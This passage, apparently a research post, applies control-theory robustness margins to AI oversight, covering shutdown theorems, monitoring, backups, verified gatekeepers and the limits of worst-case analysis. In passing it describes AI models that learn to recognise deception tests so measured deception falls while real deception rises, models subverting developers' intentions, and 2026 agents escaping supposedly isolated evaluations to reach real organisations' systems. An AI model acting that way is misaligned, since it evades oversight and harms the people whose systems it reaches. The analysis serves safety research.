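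Other published numbers describe how fast the safeguards work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff are then expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. An agent could therefore keep running for about an hour after a concern surfaces. Whether that is safe depends on how much damage the agent can do in that time, just as a feedback loop's tolerance for delay depends on how fast the plant changes.

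A verdict that a model is below a capability threshold similarly leaves out how far below it is. For example, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm once a model reaches the High level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached this level for AI self-improvement.

A sample framework on METR's website partly provides a better answer. It sets its thresholds conservatively because simple benchmarks only approximate dangerous capabilities. It also commits the developer to forecasting how much training compute its models would need to exceed the thresholds. If the forecast were three times the current amount, the developer would have a margin measured in training compute, which it controls, and could compare that margin with the error of its past forecasts.

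Choosing the unit in which to measure the error can be the hardest part. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed shared limits on AI capabilities, based on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models could therefore be equally far from the limit in perplexity even though one is much more capable. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because those values come from its internal code.

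Outside assessors may help fix another omission by listing the errors that an assessment does not cover. OpenAI signed agreements with four groups in November, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions and that any reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Its reports will list the questions it could not assess.

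### A form for reporting tolerances

The table below is a reporting form with seven entries for each assumption, filled in for Nayebi's single-decision shutdown theorem with the earlier example weights. The first two columns concern the claim that the agent fails with a probability of at most 1%. The third concerns the separate claim that the agent benefits people on average.

| Entry | Learned utility | Planning | The person's judgement |
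|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The agent's learned utility matches the true one | The agent follows the best policy | The person switches the agent off whenever its action would be worse than shutdown |
| Distance used | Largest difference in total utility over all histories | Regret, in true utility | Share of decisions that the person gets wrong |
| Perturbation class | Any error up to the limit, including wrong weights | Any policy with regret up to the limit | Any pattern of mistakes up to the limit |
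| Largest tolerated error | 0.00007, if planning is perfect | 0.0003, if the learned utility is exact | None in the theorem; 25% by the argument below |
| Rate of degradation | An extra 0.0001 adds up to 1.4 percentage points to the failure probability | An extra 0.0001 adds up to 0.36 points | An extra 1% of mistakes costs up to 0.02 in average benefit |
| Measured error and method | **Not measured** | **Not measured** | **Not measured** |
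| Errors not covered | True statements that leave out something important | Attackers who modify the agent | Messages that make the person's mistakes more likely |

The theorem gives no tolerance for the person's mistakes, and Nayebi shows that these can matter a great deal. If an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1 and the person always approves, a perfectly corrigible agent takes the harmful action every time. To derive a tolerance, suppose the agent never fails and its task is worth 0.5 on average with a person who always judges correctly. Task values lie between −1 and 1, so each mistake lowers the value by at most 2. If the person makes a mistake in a fraction e of decisions, the average is at least 0.5 − 2e, which is positive as long as e is below 25%.

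The form should also record whether a tolerated error is the exact limit or a lower bound on it. The small-gain theorem gives an exact limit, but the figures for the shutdown theorem are lower bounds from its proof, so the agent might tolerate larger errors.

Filling in the "not measured" row would take different work for each column. For the learned utility, a developer could check only the weaker, average-error version of the theorem, which lets the truthfulness utility misjudge about one history in 8,700 if everything else is exact. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, the developer would have to test about 26,000 histories, drawn at random from the policies that the proof compares, and find no mistakes. The people or tools checking the utility's judgments would also have to be wrong less than once in 8,700 cases, or the test would mostly measure their errors. Nayebi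 suggests building this utility from factual accuracy tests such as TruthfulQA, but notes that such tests work for chats of about 4,000 tokens and will need richer data for agents that use tools for hours.

Planning error is harder to measure because measuring it requires knowing how well the best possible policy would do. If a longer search finds a better policy, the regret is at least the difference in performance between the two. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the regret is small.

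The person's error rate is the easiest of the three to measure. A developer could mix proposals with known effects into the person's normal work and count the wrong decisions. With a tolerance of 25%, a few dozen proposals might be enough if they are as hard to judge as the real ones.

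## Why might the methods not carry over to learned agents?

Several researchers have proposed using control theory to align AI systems. Most of their proposals describe what the theory could contribute but do not state how wrong an assumption can be before a guarantee fails.

### What the proposals offer

Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control* that formal control theory should be central to alignment research. Perrier divides an AI system into ten layers, from physical hardware through the training process and the model's behaviour up to social institutions. Each layer has its own measurements and means of correction. Control theory would describe how the layers affect each other, for example by bounding how much a disturbance in one layer can change the next.

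In Perrier's worked example, a network's weights change during training by a chosen correction plus random noise. The controller receives only a noisy score that depends on the weights, such as a toxicity rating. An LQG controller keeps the score near its target by minimizing the expected penalty for errors and corrections. Perrier gives no stability margin, and LQG guarantees none in general, but the simplest version of this example has a good one. With a single weight, equal penalties for errors and corrections, and equal amounts of noise in the weight and the score, the loop stays stable until each correction has 3.2 times its assumed effect.

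With more weights, some changes to the weights leave the score the same. A controller that measures only the score cannot detect these changes, so training noise accumulates in those directions. If each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in one such direction, the weights will typically have drifted by about 1 after 10,000 steps, and the score can stay on target throughout.

Another argument that the methods carry over concerns AI systems that keep learning after deployment or help build their successors. If small errors in their values grew with every round of change, no starting point would be accurate enough. In the one-state loop without feedback, a deviation of one in a million takes 76 steps to exceed 1. With feedback, the loop recovers from any starting deviation, as long as the sensor reports more than 20% and less than 220% of the true value. Developers could use evaluations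 and interpretability tools as sensors, and further training as the correction. This argument doesn't provide a margin for AI systems, but it explains why a crude correction might be enough.

Dalrymple and colleagues state a numerical tolerance in a footnote. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, then the policy should do so in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this bound is only 37% if ε is 0.1%, and ε has to be about 0.001% for it to reach 99%.

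A £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), first directed by Dalrymple, set out to put this approach into practice. It planned to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". The programme dropped its plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team because, as Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary skills anyway.

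The programme later cancelled a second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the pace of progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, its current director, Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. These reasons concern the speed and politics of AI development, so the changes don't settle whether a world model can be accurate enough.

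*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on control theory and language models. One theorem it reviews concerns a single self-attention layer, which lets a language model combine information from different tokens. The theorem gives conditions under which no prompt of k tokens can make the layer produce a particular output. If that output is harmful, the largest such k is a margin against attackers, measured in tokens. But the theorem covers only one layer, and its formula contains a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the layer's weights, so the guaranteed k may be very small.

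Another method in the survey, LiSeCo, shifts a model's internal activations by the smallest amount that puts them in a region a trained classifier labels as safe. The guarantee therefore depends on the classifier. Nosrati and colleagues note that LiSeCo also relies on local linear approximations and leaves long-term safety unresolved.

They also describe a variant of the Mamba-2 architecture that makes its internal dynamics stable by replacing every non-negative coefficient with −0.00001. But an error of 0.00001 in one of those coefficients is enough to remove that stability.

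### No nominal model for values

A margin for an AI system's values would need a description of the intended values and a way to measure departures from it. Perrier considers the related objection that large models are too complex and nonlinear for classical control, and replies that robust and stochastic control are designed for uncertain systems and that approximate models can still give useful safety bounds.

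The small-gain theorem helps answer the objection about complexity because it requires only a limit on the size of the unknown part of the system. But someone still has to find that limit. Engineers can measure the response of many disk drives and compare it with their model, but developers have no comparable way to measure how far a language model's values are from the intended ones.

Feedback can work with a much cruder model, and a thermostat works without any model of the house. But feedback still needs a target, a measurement of the deviation, and a correction that pushes in the right direction. In the one-state loop, a correction with the wrong sign makes the deviation grow by a factor of 2.2 at every step. Similarly, if developers trained an AI model against a test for deception and it mainly learned to recognise the test, actual deception could rise while measured deception fell.

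Distances exist for some parts of the problem, such as the STARC distance for reward functions and Afriat's index for choices. But to use STARC on a trained model, a developer would first have to infer a reward function from the model's behaviour, which requires a behavioural model that may be wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person in a world model and proving safety for every behaviour in the set. This set is a perturbation class. A larger set is more likely to include what people actually do, but it leaves fewer actions that the verifier can prove safe.

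### Doubts about formal verification

Sceptics of formal verification make a similar objection about models of the physical world. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he thinks it would be very hard to collect accurate enough data about initial conditions to prove strong guarantees about AI systems in the real world. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the demands of one kind of proposal to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. It supports using AI to develop verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

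Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount. Every other safety strategy also depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes its assumptions explicit. An AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous would show that accurate models are possible.

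The last reply is the weakest. Feedback controllers often succeed with crude models because they correct their mistakes as they go. A dangerous AI system could do the same, and its success wouldn't give anyone a model accurate enough for a proof.

In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a proponent of provably safe AI who had written about it with Ben Goldhaber agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but not with his conclusions. The commenter expects AI systems to become much better at mathematics over the next decade, and also expects people to face much more powerful adversaries.

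Another talk, *Provably Safe AI*, describes a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool converted what the network had learned into a Python program, and the researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. The speaker thinks it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

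Unlike harm to a person, though, addition has an exact specification. Verification has the best prospects where people wrote the rules themselves, as they did for software. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which a formally verified operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. She also expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI systems produce more of the proofs. People will still have to check those, even with better theorem-proving.

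### Errors that an optimiser finds

An optimiser can turn errors that are harmless on average into a large error by selecting for them. Suppose an agent compares several equally good plans, and its estimate of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent chooses the plan with the highest estimate, which is the one with the highest error because the plans are equally good.

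| Number of plans compared | Average overestimate of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The estimates are equally accurate in every row, so testing them on randomly selected plans would not reveal the difference. If the errors were heavy-tailed, the overestimate would grow even faster. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a safety specification may need to be highly accurate if an AI system with strong planning abilities is to optimise against it.

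Control theorists have a good reply, because their worst-case methods never relied on average errors. The H-infinity norm is already calculated for the most damaging form of the disturbance. Perrier also points to game-theoretic control, in which a controller tries to minimise a cost that an adversary tries to maximise. In the one-state loop, an opponent could pick a new error in *a* at every step without making the loop unstable, as long as no error exceeded, say, 0.7.

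An agent would have to be conservative to guard against the overestimate in the last row, subtracting 4.9 from the estimate for every new plan. It would then stay with a familiar plan even when a new one appeared better by 4. This would be far too cautious if the agent had examined only one new plan, because an error of 4 would then be very unlikely.

Worst-case analysis also needs a limit on what the adversary can do. For an aircraft, the strongest plausible gust stays about the same from year to year. A learned agent may find actions its designers didn't consider, and a more capable successor may find more, so a limit that was correct for one model can be wrong for the next.

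### Assumptions that fail outright

Margins also apply only to assumptions that can be slightly wrong. In 2026, AI agents reached real organisations' systems from evaluations that their developers had thought were isolated. The open route to the internet made the assumption of isolation completely false, and no analysis that varied the parameters of an isolated test would have covered it.

Engineers handle such failures with monitors and backups. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that checks, as it drives, whether the assumptions in its world model still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over, with a more limited specification and weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Ammann's programme also includes plans to check whether incoming observations are consistent with the model of the environment.

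A backup has its own margin, measured in time. Suppose the controller of the one-state loop fails completely when the state is 1, and the backup can push by at most 1 at each step. Without control, the state grows by 20% a step. The backup can reverse this growth only while the state is below 5, because at 5 the state grows by 1 a step, which equals the backup's largest push. The state is 4.3 after eight steps and 5.2 after nine, so the monitor has eight steps to detect the failure. A failure that nobody thought to monitor may be detected too late.

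### A margin around a badly wrong model

A large margin is reassuring only if the nominal model is roughly right. This point is central to a dispute about info-gap decision theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed for decisions under severe uncertainty. An info-gap analysis starts with a best estimate and surrounds it with ever larger sets of alternatives. An option's robustness is the size of the largest set throughout which it meets a minimum requirement. If the requirement is that the one-state loop settles, the loop's robustness equals its margin of 0.8.

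The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objected in *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012) and elsewhere that this method examines only values near the estimate. When uncertainty is severe, the estimate may be little better than a guess, and the true value may be far from it.

For example, suppose an unknown quantity could be anywhere between 0 and 100 and the best estimate is 1.2. Option A works if the quantity is between 0.4 and 2. Option B works everywhere except between 1.7 and 1.8. Option A has a robustness of 0.8 and option B only 0.5, so the method ranks A higher, even though A works on 1.6% of the range and B on 99.9%.

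Ben-Haim answers that the sets can grow without limit, so the method doesn't assume that the truth is near the estimate. Unlike ordinary worst-case analysis, it also doesn't require the analyst to specify a worst case, which may be impossible under severe uncertainty. It measures how much error each option can tolerate, and the decision maker judges whether that is enough. Ben-Haim has also derived conditions under which the more robust option is more likely to succeed, even if nobody knows the probabilities. For example, if one option works for every value up to 2 and another for every value up to 3, the second is more robust and is at least as likely to work under any probability distribution.

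His answer doesn't justify choosing A in the example. The sets could grow without limit, but the calculation of B's robustness stops at the first failure, at 1.7. For a learned agent, a large margin around one model of human preferences is therefore weak evidence if that could be the wrong kind of model. Developers would learn more by also testing a policy against several very different models.

### Margins that are hard to compute

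Even with a good nominal model, an exact margin can take too long to compute. The structured singular value gives the margin when errors have a known structure. Braatz, Young, Doyle and Morari proved in 1994 that computing it is NP-hard if some of the errors are in real parameters such as masses, so no method is likely to be both exact and fast for every such problem. Testing every combination of extreme values takes about a million tests for 20 parameters and about 10¹⁵ for 50. Even these tests can miss the worst combination, because it may lie between the extremes.

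Engineers usually compute bounds on the margin instead of its exact value. In the earlier two-channel example, the unstructured margin was only a tenth of the true one, because a signal grew tenfold in one direction and shrank to a tenth in the other. Measuring channel 1 in units ten times as large makes both gains 1, and the small-gain theorem then gives the correct margin. Changing units doesn't affect stability or the relative size of an error within one channel, so software can search for the units that give the largest guaranteed margin. It can also search for a small error that makes the loop unstable, which gives an upper bound on the margin. If the two bounds are close, the engineer doesn't need the exact value, but for real-valued parameters they can be far apart.

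Another approach is to test errors drawn at random. If 6,905 independent draws cause no failure, an engineer can be 99.9% confident that another error drawn from the same distribution has less than a 0.1% chance of causing one. The same number of draws is enough for ten uncertain parameters or ten billion, so the method is practical even for a large language model. It is least informative about rare, damaging errors, which are the ones an attacker looks for.

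### Margins that no controller can reach

In some cases no controller can provide the desired margin. Hendrik Bode found in the 1940s that if feedback reduces the effect of disturbances at some frequencies, where the sensitivity S is below 1, it must amplify them at others, where S is above 1. For a large class of systems that are stable without feedback, the average of ln|S| over all frequencies is zero when the controller acts in discrete steps and is itself stable. An unstable plant makes the average positive. In the one-state loop, the average is at least ln 1.2 for any linear controller, so the peak of S is at least 1.2.

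The table compares two controllers for this loop.

| Controller | S for the slowest disturbances | S for the fastest disturbances | Deviation left after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = −x | 0.25 | 1.83 | 20% |
| u = −0.37x | 1.2 | 1.2 | 83% |

The gentler controller's S is 1.2 at every frequency, which is the lowest possible peak. It keeps the curve of L as far as possible from −1, but it corrects deviations slowly and amplifies even slow disturbances. The stronger controller suppresses slow disturbances but amplifies fast ones.

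Gunter Stein discussed this trade-off in *Respect the Unstable*, a 1989 lecture published in 2003. He compared the designer to someone digging, who can only move dirt from one frequency to another. One of his examples was the X-29, an experimental aircraft. Its designers couldn't reach the usual phase margin of 45 degrees because the aircraft was unstable without feedback and feedback could work only over a limited range of frequencies. Stein also warned that feedback stabilises an unstable plant only locally, since real actuators have limits. The backup controller that can't recover from a state above 5 is an example.

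If a learned agent's misalignment also grows when nobody corrects it, the attainable margin depends on how much the misalignment grows between corrections. The next table again uses the one-state loop, with growth of 20% a step and less frequent corrections. The third column gives the greatest distance any linear controller can keep between the curve of L and −1. The last column is for controllers that multiply the measured deviation by a fixed gain, and gives the ratio of the largest gain that keeps the loop stable to the smallest.

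| Steps between corrections | Growth between corrections | Greatest distance from −1 | Largest stable gain ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 0.83 | 11 |
| 4 | 2.1 times | 0.48 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 6.2 times | 0.16 | 1.4 |

Developers could severely misjudge the strength of their corrections and still keep the loop stable if they made a correction at every step. But they would have to know that strength to within about 16% if they made one only every ten steps, even if they aimed for the middle of the stable range.

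Unlike the X-29's designers, developers can stop a model between rounds of training and take as long as they need to evaluate it, whereas an aircraft keeps moving while its controller computes. Pausing removes the delay between measurement and correction, but developers would have to shorten the rounds to reduce the growth that happens during each one.
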